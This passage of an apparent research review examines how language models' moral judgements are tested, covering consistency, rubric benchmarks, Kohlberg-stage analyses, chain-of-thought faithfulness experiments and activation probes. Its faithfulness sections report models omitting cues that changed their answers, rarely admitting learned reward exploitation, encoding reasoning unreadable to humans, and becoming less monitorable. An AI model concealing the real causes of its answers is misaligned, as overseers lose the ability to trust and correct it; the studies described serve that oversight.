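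Averaging hid all of this. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have a stable ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. Most people in an earlier study had put the same principles at the top and bottom. Yet the averaged rankings matched none of the individual sets. Suppose a model judges stealing worse than lying with a probability of 0.9 in one order and 0.2 in the other. The average of 0.55 looks like a mild, steady preference, which the model never had. Averaging of this kind may partly explain a model's close match with average human verdicts.

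### Raising the stakes and rewording the story

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* combines changes that should matter with changes that shouldn't. Its researchers put nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in charge of three simulated jobs, each ending in one decision. In one of them, an AI support agent has to decide whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who earlier turned one down for lack of money. Either decision is defensible, so the researchers scored only whether the pattern of decisions made sense. They had four requirements:

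| Requirement | What the researchers varied | What a coherent system would do | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | The wording, in five paraphrases | Decide the same way | Eight of the nine models moved by more than 50 percentage points in at least one job |
| Monotonicity | The stakes, in five steps | Stay put or move in one direction | 22 of 27 combinations of model and job scored at least 0.9 out of 1 |
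| Decisiveness | Nothing; they ran each prompt 100 times | Usually make the same choice | In one job, six of the nine models were close to tossing a coin |
| Pareto viability | New facts that made one option better for everyone, and permitted | Choose that option | Results ranged from perfect to poor |

The models' responses to the stakes are encouraging. As the price of the upgrade rose from a trivial fee to half the customer's monthly pension, the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended it fell from 96% to 2%. But the same model also showed the largest effect of wording. In one job, at one level of stakes, its rate of taking the action differed by 99 percentage points between two paraphrases, a gap too large to be explained by chance over 100 runs. A model can therefore respond to a morally relevant fact on average while the wording determines what it does in a particular case.

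Claude failed differently in a scenario where a customer asks about a financial company's data policy. It disclosed the details almost every time, which earned it full marks for decisiveness. But it often still disclosed them after the legal team had warned that the documents contained errors and the customer had asked to read the policy online instead. When new facts settled which option was better, Claude chose the worse one in more than a quarter of the runs.

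High scores also need careful interpretation. In a job about a chemical spill, several models scored well by doing what an engineer asked regardless of the stakes. The researchers acknowledge that training a model to score well on their measures might make it rigid. They also tested only three jobs, each with a scripted history. The models' decisions alone can't establish whether they have stable moral policies that wording obscures or no policy apart from their reactions to wording.

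### When a failure or a pass is good evidence

People fail tests like these too. Human moral judgements shift with the order and wording of questions, and Shaw and colleagues cite experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and lawnmower noise made them less so. Critics dispute the quality of those experiments, but few people would claim that such influences never affect human judgement. If one failure showed that a system doesn't reason about people, it would show the same about humans.

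Comparing models with people is more useful when it reveals failures that people don't share. The people in Cheung and colleagues' study had no general tendency to answer "no", and the answers of those in Saim and Jiang's study didn't shift with the emotions as the models' answers did. These results are evidence that the models' answers depend on something that human answers don't. Wasson and colleagues consider it unsettled whether the order of the options affects models more than it affects people.

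A model can also fail because the test is flawed. The altered story may be confusing, or the experimenter's answer may be wrong, as with the apple and the pantry, where most readers disagreed with the benchmark. Researchers can check for this by giving the altered version to people who haven't seen the original. If these readers disagree about the answer, the story needs fixing. Blaming the test is reasonable for the film festival story, where the downside of waiting is a matter of judgement, but not when a model's answer about whom to save changes because "Case 1" was relabelled "(A)".

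Wasson and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning because they needed to read probabilities from the first word of the answer. Their result therefore applies to immediate answers, which are not always the ones users see. Models that reason first sometimes reach different conclusions, and nobody has yet shown whether they would rank wrongs more consistently.

No finite number of passed tests can rule out a shortcut. Slater and colleagues mention shortcuts as one possible explanation of GPT-5's success, and Wasson and colleagues note that a process with no moral content could produce a perfect ranking. For example, if a system ranked wrongs by how violent their descriptions sounded, its rankings would be completely transitive.

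Some tests are still much harder to pass by shortcut than others. A system could use one shortcut to predict whether Mara will hide the box and another to infer what she knew from the fact that she hid it, but the two would have to agree across hundreds of new cases. GPT-4o's answers didn't agree in this way. Repeating the test on current models would be one of the more informative experiments.

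## Studies of the quality of the reasons models give

Two advisers might both say that Mara is not much to blame. One explains that everybody makes mistakes. The other says that she thought the noodles were leftovers from the meeting, that she could have checked the lid, and that her colleague still has no lunch. The second explanation is better, and a reader can see this without knowing whether it influenced the adviser's verdict. Several groups of researchers have judged models' stated reasons in this way, as pieces of writing. Testing whether the reasons are also faithful, meaning that they report what caused the verdict, requires different experiments.

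### Five tasks in a moral answer

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, divide moral reasoning into five tasks. In the fridge case, they would look like this:

1. **Identifying** the relevant features, such as Mara's belief, the name on the lid and the missing lunch.
2. **Weighting** them, by dividing 100 points among them.
3. **Assigning reasons**, by saying why each feature matters. Her belief matters because people are usually less to blame for what they do unknowingly.
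4. **Synthesising** the reasons into an overall judgement.
5. **Noticing missing information**, such as whether she looked at the lid.

In the first experiment, six language models and 22 members of the public worked through 12 stories from published research. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old. The researchers picked the best human answer to each story, and 590 other people compared the answers in pairs. No model did significantly worse than these human answers on any of the five tasks, and every model did better on at least one.

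Kilov and colleagues suspected that these stories, like most of those in the survey by Snoswell and colleagues, made the task much easier for the models. The wording can also help, because saying that Mara "stole" a lunch suggests that she did wrong. For a second experiment, they took 12 new stories from an unpublished collection, removed morally loaded language and embedded the relevant facts among irrelevant ones.

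The table shows how often assessors would prefer each model's answer to the human one on the first task, which was to identify what matters. The percentages are calculated from the researchers' statistical estimates.

| Model | Published stories | New stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No reliable difference |
| o1 | 56% | No reliable difference |
| DeepSeek Chat | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
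| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No reliable difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |

Claude and Gemini also did worse than people at weighting the features in the new stories. No model differed reliably from people in assigning reasons or reaching a conclusion, and Gemini was better than people at noticing missing information. The models' main weakness was therefore identifying what mattered, and they explained it about as well as people did.

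The missing highlights may not explain the whole change. The models also couldn't have memorised the new stories, different people wrote the human answers, and most of the assessors lived in the United Kingdom instead of North America. Giving models the same story with and without the highlights would isolate the effect of the highlights.

The assessors' ratings may also be unreliable. Kilov and colleagues had professional philosophers respond to the new stories too, and assessors rated their answers no higher than the public's. Philosophers may be no better at this task, or the assessors may not have recognised better answers. On average, 73% of assessors agreed on which answer in a pair was better, but eight people choosing at random would average 64% agreement.

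### Marking answers against experts' criteria

Experts can instead write down in advance what a good answer should contain. For *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) recruited 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy to do this for 1,000 dilemmas. In some, a person wants advice, such as an expedition leader whose most reliable climber shows early signs of altitude sickness. In others, an AI system has to make the decision itself, such as a chess tutor that could give less help to students who have come to depend on it.

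Each dilemma has a rubric, a list of 20 to 49 marking criteria, which a second expert reviewed. Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). An answer earns the weight by meeting a positive criterion or by avoiding a negative one, and its score is the weight it earns as a share of the total. A short invented rubric for Mara shows how this works:

| Criterion | Weight | Does the answer do this? | Earned |
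|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises that Mara may have thought the food was for everyone | +3 | Yes | 3 |
| Weighs her honest mistake against her failure to check the lid | +3 | No | 0 |
| Suggests a way to put things right | +2 | Yes | 2 |
| Advises her to hide the box | −3 | No | 3 |

The answer earns 8 points out of 11, or 73%, although it never weighs the considerations against each other.

The language model GPT-oss-120b does the marking. When Chiu and colleagues compared its decisions with a human expert's, it scored 76 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and wrongly awarded criteria. Its marking is therefore useful for averages over many criteria but not very reliable for any one of them.

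The researchers mainly marked the models' chains of thought, although some companies release only summaries of these. They report the results for 14 models under five headings:

| Heading | What the criteria ask | Share of all criteria | Average satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying | Does it find the relevant considerations? | 39% | 52.7% |
| Clear process | Is the reasoning systematic and well supported? | 13% | 53.6% |
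| Logical process | Does it explain how the considerations interact? | 24% | 47.9% |
| Helpful outcome | Does it clarify the options and their implications? | 16% | 50.1% |
| Harmless outcome | Does it avoid illegal or harmful advice? | 8% | 81.1% |

The paper's text gives lower averages, such as 41.5% for logical process, but its scores for the individual models average 47.9%. By either average, models were much better at avoiding harmful advice than at integrating considerations. Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026), in a blog post also titled *MoReBench*, illustrate this with the chess tutor. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned that the system might hinder genuine learning, but its answer didn't reflect this concern. GPT-5-mini weighed the gain in independence against the loss of support, then proposed an adaptive approach.

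These scores partly measure how much a model writes down. Chiu and colleagues found that a smaller model outscored the largest one in every model family they tested at several sizes. They suggest that larger models may do more of their reasoning internally, while smaller ones have to write it out. When they adjusted the scores for length, the largest model scored highest in most families. *Notes on MoReBench*, a LessWrong post, predicts that the benchmark will become less informative about newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, which do more of their reasoning internally.

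It is also unclear what score a good answer should get. Chiu and colleagues had experts in philosophy write answers of about 500 words to 30 of the dilemmas. They assigned conclusions at random to one group and had another group argue for the opposite conclusions. The best answers averaged 0.53 in one group and 0.55 in the other, out of a possible 1, which suggests that the rubrics don't favour either side. Because even experts who were trying to write well scored far below 1, a model that also does so hasn't necessarily reasoned badly.

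Rubrics that accept either conclusion might still reward a particular way of arguing. *Rethinking Diversity-Preserving RL for Pluralistic Alignment* reports that when rubrics supply the training reward, high-scoring answers to moral questions are often more alike than the questions' apparent openness would suggest.

### When models write the criteria

Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that MoReBench makes models look worse than they are. Lazar also co-wrote the study by Kilov and colleagues. Zhu and Lazar's first objection is that people answering a dilemma rarely mention every consideration that might matter, and leaving one out doesn't show that they are unaware of it.

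They therefore asked models to write a rubric for each dilemma, as the experts had. The judge from MoReBench then checked whether the point of each human criterion appeared anywhere in the model's rubric. The table compares the results with the models' scores for ordinary answers to the same 100 dilemmas.

| Model | Human criteria captured in its own rubric | Score for its open answers |
|---|---|---|
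| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

Zhu and Lazar also object to the human rubrics. The experts were instructed to write criteria that reflect what most good answers would include, not one particular line of argument. GPT-5.4 checked all 11,450 criteria for the 500 public dilemmas and proposed rewriting those that broke this rule. Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the proposals, and 44% of the criteria were rewritten. For example, one criterion required an answer to say that refusing medication would leave a therapist with an unclear path forward. The new version requires only that the answer address the practical implications of refusing. With the rewritten criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from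 70.9% to 89.3%.

The complaint is fair, but the measured rate of the fault depends on which model judges the criteria. GPT-5.4 was the strictest of the three models that Zhu and Lazar compared. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, all three agreed that 24% of the human criteria and 6% of the models' own broke the rule. By that measure the human rubrics still look worse, but the fault is much less common than the 44% figure would imply.

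Making a criterion more general also makes it easier to meet. Zhu and Lazar rescored five models on the changed criteria alone, and each now satisfied at least 94% of them. Over the whole benchmark, Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2%. The original scores were probably too low because some criteria were too narrow, but criteria that almost every answer meets can't be used to distinguish a good moral argument from a mediocre one.

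### Listing considerations and weighing them

Llama 3.2 3B is tiny by current standards, with about 3 billion parameters, yet its rubrics captured 81.2% of the human criteria. It trailed Claude Opus 4.6 by 8 points at writing rubrics and by more than 16 in open answers. Llama 3.1 8B captured more of the criteria than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Either very small models reason about morality nearly as well as some of the strongest, or writing a rubric tests a much easier skill.

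The second explanation is more plausible. The judge checks only whether a point appears somewhere on the list, so a longer list has more chances to match. In one sample of 100 dilemmas, GPT-5.4 wrote about 36 criteria for each, compared with the experts' 23. Many points, such as considering everyone affected, also apply to almost any dilemma. Researchers could find out how much this matters by checking the human criteria for one dilemma against a list written for another. If the wrong list still covered 60% of the criteria, the 81% result would be much less impressive.

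A list of reasons can be complete without showing how much each one matters. An adviser might tell Mara's manager that Mara made an honest mistake, that she could have checked the lid and that the colleague went hungry. The manager still needs to know whether failing to check was serious enough to deserve a reprimand.

In one of Zhu and Lazar's examples, a research leader has to decide whether to retract a paper over the objections of its first author. The human criterion requires an answer to consider the possible legal consequences and explain how they affect the reasoning, while the matching criterion from a model requires only that the answer acknowledge the legal risks. DeepSeek V3.2's answer met the model's criterion but failed the human one. Zhu and Lazar treat such extra conditions as a flaw, because each criterion was supposed to test one thing. Splitting the criterion in two would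 follow that rule, but deleting the second half would remove the test of whether an answer weighs the legal consequences.

Across 11 models, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 points found only in a model's rubric and 2,542 found only in the human one. Nearly half of the models' extra points concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as suggesting concrete steps, and Zhu and Lazar accept that some of these may not be moral considerations. The model and human rubrics were about even on consequences, harms and benefits. In a dilemma about whether a journalist should write an article that might revive a disgraced singer's band, only the human rubric mentioned that someone else might write it if the journalist refused, which affects how much a refusal would achieve.

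Zhu and Lazar claim that models can both identify and weigh conflicting considerations, but their evidence that models can identify them is much stronger. They acknowledge that rubrics can't properly test whether a recommendation follows from the argument before it.

### Principled language and Kohlberg's stages

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) assesses reasons by type, using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's theory that moral reasoning develops through six stages. People appeal to punishment and self-interest at Stages 1 and 2, to social expectations and rules at Stages 3 and 4, and to abstract principles at Stages 5 and 6. Someone who leaves the noodles alone for fear of being caught is reasoning at Stage 1, while someone who does so out of respect for other people's rights is reasoning at Stage 5 or 6.

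Kasat and colleagues gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, including the trolley problem and one about breaking a promise. A language model then assigned more than 600 answers to stages of moral development. It put 86% of them at Stages 5 and 6, compared with about 20% in the researchers' human baseline. It put 10% at Stage 4, compared with about half of human reasoning. The researchers call this "moral ventriloquism" because they think training has given models the language of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally leads to it.

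The high stages are poor evidence for that conclusion, because a model trained on adults' writing and raters' preferences would probably use principled language from the start, whether or not the principles influenced its choices. Such a model need not repeat human development. The study couldn't have observed such development anyway, because it compared finished models of different sizes instead of following one model through its training.

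Kasat and colleagues also found that each model stayed at nearly the same stage in every dilemma, and they take this as a sign that the models weren't reasoning about the particular problem. But a stage is a coarse label, and a committed Kantian might argue from principle in all six dilemmas while paying close attention to each. The models' choices did depend on the dilemma. Almost all the models chose to break the rule in the trolley, stolen-food and promise dilemmas, and almost all followed it in one about whether a doctor should tell the truth.

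Their most interesting result is that some models' choices didn't fit their arguments. GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B had the largest gaps. They argued at Stages 5 and 6 but chose actions that the researchers associate with Stages 3 and 4. This would be a failure if a model argued that theft was justified and then declined to steal. However, Kohlberg classified people by their reasons because someone can defend either option at any stage. Kasat and colleagues' analysis treats breaking the rule as the choice that fits principled reasoning, but a doctor who tells a patient the truth out of respect for her autonomy is following a rule for a principled reason. Checking whether each argument supports the option the model chose would be more informative.

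The paper's numbers also need caution because several conflict. Kasat and colleagues measure how far each model's mix of stages is from the human one, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). They report values from about 0.20 to 0.76 in one place, but say in another that every model is above 0.60. Their main table puts 10% of all answers at Stage 4, but a breakdown by model shows Stage 4 answers from only two of the 13 models, at about 11% each, which would be less than 2% overall. These conflicts make the exact distance between models and people uncertain, but they don't affect the finding that models favour principled language.

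The researchers acknowledge that their argument may be circular, since Kohlberg's highest stages resemble what developers train models to say. As a partial check, they point to a coding model, Qwen3-30B Coder, which they say had less moral training and reached lower stages than its general-purpose counterparts. But in their table it averages 5.33, higher than the 5.00 for Qwen3-32B, the general-purpose model closest to it in size.

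### Knowing a reason and using it

A model that explains Mara's case well has shown some moral knowledge. It can find her belief in the story, connect that belief to blame and recognise that she could have checked the lid. Its explanation is stronger evidence of this knowledge when the story is new and the important facts are mixed in with others. These studies make it hard to maintain that language models lack the concepts needed for moral argument.

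A model may have that knowledge without using it to reach a verdict. The philosophers who wrote answers for MoReBench argued for conclusions that the researchers had assigned at random. Their reasons were good, and scored about equally well on both sides, but had not determined the conclusions. A language model could likewise write an excellent defence of a verdict it had reached in some other way.

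Chiu and colleagues also used a separate set of 150 examples to test whether models can argue from an assigned moral theory. Across the five theories tested, models averaged 66% when arguing as Kantians and 65% as utilitarians, compared with 58% for virtue ethics. A model that can supply both Kantian and utilitarian arguments shows some knowledge of each theory, but this doesn't establish which of them, if either, guides its verdicts when no theory is specified. Zhu and Lazar likewise say that their results don't settle whether models judge for the right sort of reasons.

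For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether a model's stated reason is what produced its judgement. If Mara reads in a model's answer that she could have checked the lid, she can consider whether that is true and how much it counts against her. It matters more when the model makes the decision itself, as it would for the patient moved down a transplant list.

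## Experiments on whether stated reasons produced the verdict

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that accurately reflects the factors that caused an output. A plausible explanation only has to convince readers. If a model excuses Mara because of the word "leftovers" but cites her mistaken belief, its explanation is plausible but unfaithful. Citing the word would be faithful, but nobody would think it a good reason. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) adds that a chain of thought can reflect what a model relied on and still be incorrect.

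To test faithfulness, experimenters have to change something and see what happens to the answer.

### Adding a cue that shifts the answer

The most common test works like this:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a cue that favours a different answer, such as a professor's opinion.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to the answer that the cue favoured.
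4. Check whether the model's explanation admits that the cue influenced it.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this design in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They used cues such as a suggested answer or a pattern in the position of the right answers to the example questions. The cues shifted the models' answers, but the models justified the new answers on other grounds in their chains of thought.

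Turpin and colleagues also asked models questions in which a social stereotype could affect the answer. The models' answers fitted the stereotypes, but their explanations didn't mention them. In a hypothetical case, food goes missing from an office fridge while a cleaner and a manager are nearby. A model might blame the cleaner and cite the bag he was carrying, even though it would have blamed him without the bag. A reader who saw only the explanation would have no reason to suspect prejudice.

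In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues tested newer models with special training in reasoning. According to Young's summary of their results in *Lie to Me* (2026), when a cue had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Chains of thought that left out the cue tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't simply being brief. Chen and colleagues also found that when models had learned in training to exploit cues for reward, their chains of thought mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

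Young then ran a similar test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. They answered 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and text cues changed 10,276 answers. The models disclosed the cue in 69.7% of these cases, and rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed it in 74.8% of cases, almost twice the rate Chen and colleagues had found. Young suggests this is because his cues were more explicit, his definition of disclosure was broader, and the model may have changed in the meantime. A model's disclosure rate therefore depends on the test and shouldn't be read as a fixed trait.

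Young measured disclosure in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each chain relied on the cue. In the second, a program searched the chains for keywords such as "professor", and a panel of three other models judged the chains that contained none.

| Cue | Answers changed | Disclosed, according to Claude | Disclosed, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
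| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What the automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Young relies mainly on Claude's judgements and concludes that models are least open about social pressure. This would be worrying for social verdicts, but under the keyword search, the professor's opinion is the most frequently disclosed cue. A chain of thought might mention the professor, work through the question and reach the professor's answer as if independently. The keyword search counts that as disclosure, while Claude might not. Even a bare mention would alert a reader that the opinion could have mattered.

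The figure in the first row may also be low because the cue sometimes had no influence for the chain to disclose. That cue changed only about 11% of answers, and some of those might have changed anyway, because models sometimes answer differently when asked twice. Young ran each question only once without a cue, so it's unclear how many changes were due to chance.

Users may also see less of a model's reasoning than researchers do. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares models' chains of thought with their answers. Of 10,506 cases in which a cue had influenced the answer, the cue was acknowledged only in the chain of thought in 55.4% and in neither place in 11.8%. If someone tells a chatbot that Mara's manager considers her a thief, the reply might blame her without mentioning the manager, even if the chain of thought mentioned him or her. Reading the chain may also become less reliable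 as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Researchers disagree about how much an omitted cue shows. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) takes the position in its title, while *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) holds that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the cue. Suppose the manager's opinion leads a model to pay more attention to Mara's failure to check the lid, and the model then blames her for that failure. Its explanation omits the manager, but the reason it gives did contribute to the verdict. The cue test shows that such an explanation is incomplete, but not whether the stated reasons had any effect.

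### Cutting or corrupting the written reasoning

Experimenters can test whether stated reasons produced a verdict by altering the model's chain of thought. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut chains short, paraphrased them and inserted mistakes. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) explains that if the answer stays the same after such changes, the model probably wrote the reasoning to fit an answer it would have given anyway. By the measure Lanham's team used, faithfulness rose with model size up to 13 billion parameters and then fell.

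That fall may occur because larger models can already reach the answer without written reasoning, so deleting the reasoning doesn't change their answer. It doesn't necessarily mean that they are less honest. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* also points out that Lanham and colleagues had tested only one family of models.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, used a more controlled version:

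1. Take a question that the model answered correctly in at least three written steps.
2. Put an error into one step, for instance by changing "she buys 3 more apples" to "she buys 7 more apples".
3. Delete everything after that step and have the model continue.
4. See whether it ignores the error, corrects it or follows it to a wrong answer.

Gemma-2-9B, a small model from Google, followed 3.9% of the errors in easy maths problems, 22.3% in knowledge questions and 40.9% in a set of hard reasoning tasks. The written step had affected the answer when the model followed an error. If the model ignored the error, the step hadn't determined the answer, but it might still have been a true report of what the network had computed. Jia and Mu acknowledge that their test measures only whether the text affects the answer, so it can't show whether the text describes the model's internal computation.

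### Changing the fact that the explanation calls decisive

For the fridge case, a more direct test is to let the model's own explanation determine which facts to change:

1. Ask for a verdict on Mara and the reason for it.
2. Identify the fact that the explanation treats as decisive, such as her belief that the food was for everyone.
3. Change that fact, leave the rest of the story alone, and ask for a new verdict without showing the model its earlier explanation.
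4. Separately, change details that the explanation didn't mention.

Suppose that two models both excuse Mara and both cite her belief. An experimenter runs each version of the story 100 times and gets these invented results:

| Version of the story | Model A blames her | Model B blames her |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 times | 10 times |
| She read the name on the lid, but the story still says "leftovers" | 85 times | 14 times |
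| She still thinks the food is for everyone, but "leftovers" becomes "a free sample" | 12 times | 70 times |

Model A's verdict depends on the fact cited in its explanation. Model B's verdict hardly depends on the fact cited in its explanation, but depends heavily on a word that is not in its explanation. B's explanation is therefore unfaithful, even if it is identical to A's.

An unchanged verdict is sometimes harder to interpret. If the story also says that Mara was close to fainting, a model might excuse her for that once her mistaken belief is removed, even if the belief was what led it to excuse her in the original story. The experimenter would have to remove both excuses, then restore them one at a time.

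A changed verdict shows that the verdict depends on Mara's belief, but not that the sentence about her belief affected the verdict, because the network may have used the belief before it wrote anything. The difference may not matter much to someone who wants to know whether the model judged Mara by the right fact, but it matters more to someone who plans to catch bad decisions by reading the chain of thought.

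### Tests on moral choices and beliefs

Full faithfulness tests on social questions appear to be rare. Snoswell and colleagues found none in their survey of moral evaluations, and there don't seem to be any for judgements about emotion. Some newer experiments cover parts of the problem. Kasat and colleagues found mismatches between models' arguments and choices, which are a warning sign, but even a perfect match wouldn't show that the argument caused the choice.

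Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, ran the first half of a cue test on moral questions. They told nine models, including GPT-4o, that experts or most people favoured a certain answer, without giving an argument. Strong nudges away from the benchmark's answer reversed an average of 37.1% of the moral answers that had matched it, and strong nudges towards it reversed 36.8% of those that hadn't. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can't distinguish helpful moral pressure from harmful pressure.

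That conclusion is doubtful, because the models had matched the benchmark only 50.3% of the time before any nudge, which is about chance for questions with two options. If they couldn't identify the benchmark's answers, we would expect nudges in either direction to work equally well. But the experiment does show that a bare appeal to experts or the majority can change many moral verdicts. The test is incomplete because Kim and Flanigan didn't check whether the models' explanations disclosed the appeal.

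There is also evidence that written moral reasoning can affect what a model does. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) had models reason about the moral stakes before choosing whether to break a rule, and compared their choices with those the same models made after a non-moral task. This comparison controls for the possibility that producing any text changes a model's next choice. In scenarios that put the models under pressure, moral reasoning reduced rule-breaking to 72% of the comparison level for OLMo-3 and to 30% for Llama-3.1.

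About a third of the effect on OLMo-3 came from naming the relevant norm. The rest came with the reasoning, although OLMo-3 finished its reasoning within the length limit in only 8% of runs. These results count against the view that stated moral reasoning never affects the verdict. They don't show which of the written considerations affected it, or whether the reasoning left out other influences.

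*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, with reasoning turned on and off. Each model judged 100 moral scenarios and named the ethical framework behind its judgement, such as utilitarianism. Turning reasoning on changed 1% to 9% of a model's verdicts and 9% to 19% of the frameworks it named.

A utilitarian and a Kantian can agree about a case, so a model could change its theory and keep its verdict for good reasons. The results therefore don't prove that the models attach a theory to a verdict they have already reached. Some of the difference between the modes was also probably chance, because when Madur ran the same model three times in the same mode, the framework label varied in 4 to 22 of the 100 scenarios.

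In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rewarded small models for correct answers in the right format and tracked how their reasoning changed during training. A model with 1.5 billion parameters improved from 41% to 79% on Hi-ToM, the benchmark of nested beliefs, while its responses became 88% shorter. The smallest models often repeated the answer in place of reasoning. Training on the answers alone, with no reasoning, worked about as well.

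A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, kept writing long chains of reasoning that tracked who knew what. Lu and colleagues removed the conclusions from these chains and gave the rest to GPT-4o-mini, which then did much better on questions with four layers of belief. The chains therefore contained useful information about the characters' beliefs. But the model that wrote them may not have relied on them, since other models in the study had learned to answer without any written reasoning.

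### When a model needs the written steps

Most of these failures may come from questions that the models could answer without writing anything down. A network can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces each token, because the text passes through a fixed number of layers. If a problem takes more successive steps than the layers allow, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so those written steps help cause the answer. If this is right, written reasoning may affect the answers to hard questions even when it has no effect on easy ones.

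Jia and Mu's results support this. When they changed numbers in the working, Gemma followed the error in 3.9% of easy maths problems but in 64.5% of harder ones with many arithmetic steps. The argument also weakens the case that cue tests make against chains of thought. Many of Young's questions were graduate-level science problems, but a cue that supplies an answer makes even a hard question easy because the model can skip the work.

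However, a chain of thought can be necessary and still leave out something important. A model might have to write out who saw what in a long office dispute, but not write down that it favours the manager over the cleaner. Young also cites Roger and Greenblatt, who showed that models can encode reasoning in text in a way that human readers can't interpret.

A quick verdict on Mara probably doesn't need written steps, because the story is short and there is only one belief to track. According to *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026), leading models now often pass compact tests like the one about Sally and Anne, though they still do worse than humans on harder ones. All five of Madur's models agreed on 79 of the 100 moral scenarios with reasoning off or at its minimum, and turning it on rarely changed a verdict. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) finds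 that reasoning models generally do no better on theory-of-mind tests than comparable models without such training, and that limiting the length of their reasoning improves their scores. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) is more favourable to reasoning.

A model that doesn't need written reasons may still follow them. On Jia and Mu's hard tasks, Gemma followed 16.2% of planted errors in recognising sarcasm but 72.3% in causal judgement, which asks who or what caused an outcome. That is fairly close to deciding whether Mara is to blame, so a bad written reason might well change the verdict. But the 72.3% is probably too high, because human checkers found that the automatic scoring had marked some correct answers as errors on tasks like this one, where the answer is a word or a letter. In a small random sample from the hard tasks, they put the overall rate at 24%,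 compared with 44% under the automatic scoring. Jia and Mu also tested only small models, so it's unclear how a current large one would behave.

An assistant's written reasoning is more likely to affect its verdict if it has to read a week of office messages and work out who knew about the noodles before it judges anyone. An experimenter could insert a false step into that reasoning, such as a note that Mara had replied to a message naming the owner, and see whether the assistant starts to blame her. If it kept excusing her without correcting the note, its record of who knew what would be a poor guide to how it reached its verdict.

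## Evidence from inside the network

Researchers with access to a network's activations can study its mechanism directly instead of relying on what the model writes. Some of their methods can establish much more than others.

### Probes, steering and targeted interventions

The simplest method uses a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read information from a model's activations. For the fridge case, they would run the model on several hundred stories. Mara would think the food is for everyone in half of them and know it isn't in the rest. The researchers would save the activations from the end of each story, train the probe to tell the two groups apart, and test it on new stories. If it classified 95% of these correctly, the activations would have to contain some information correlated with Mara's belief. That information might only be whether the word "leftovers" appears,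 unless the researchers had varied the wording independently. Even if the information did concern her belief, the model might not use it. A probe could probably also detect whether a story is in the past tense, which has nothing to do with blame.

Steering tests whether a representation can affect the output. Researchers average the activations from the stories in which Mara knew, and subtract the average from the stories in which she didn't. The result is a direction, v. While the model reads a new story, they add a multiple of v to its activations:

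new activation = old activation + α × v

If the model blames Mara more as α increases, a change along this direction can affect the verdict. But the change may be larger than any that occurs in normal use. Characters who knowingly take other people's food are probably nastier in other ways too, so v might also partly represent nastiness. The experiment also can't show that the model relies on this direction without the intervention.

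A targeted causal intervention starts from a hypothesis about the steps the network follows. Researchers run the model on two stories, copy particular activations from one run into the other, and let the network finish. They use the hypothesis to predict the answer after the swap, and score it by the share of cases in which the network gives that answer. The copied activations come from a run on a real story, so they are less likely to be abnormal than steered ones. The most convincing prediction is an answer that neither story would have produced alone, because few rival hypotheses would predict it.

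### How a model tracks what two people believe

Wentao Zhu and colleagues used probes to read different characters' beliefs from a network, and changed its performance by altering those representations. Their work did not show how the network gets from the story to the answer. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) used targeted interventions to work out how language models answer simple questions about belief.

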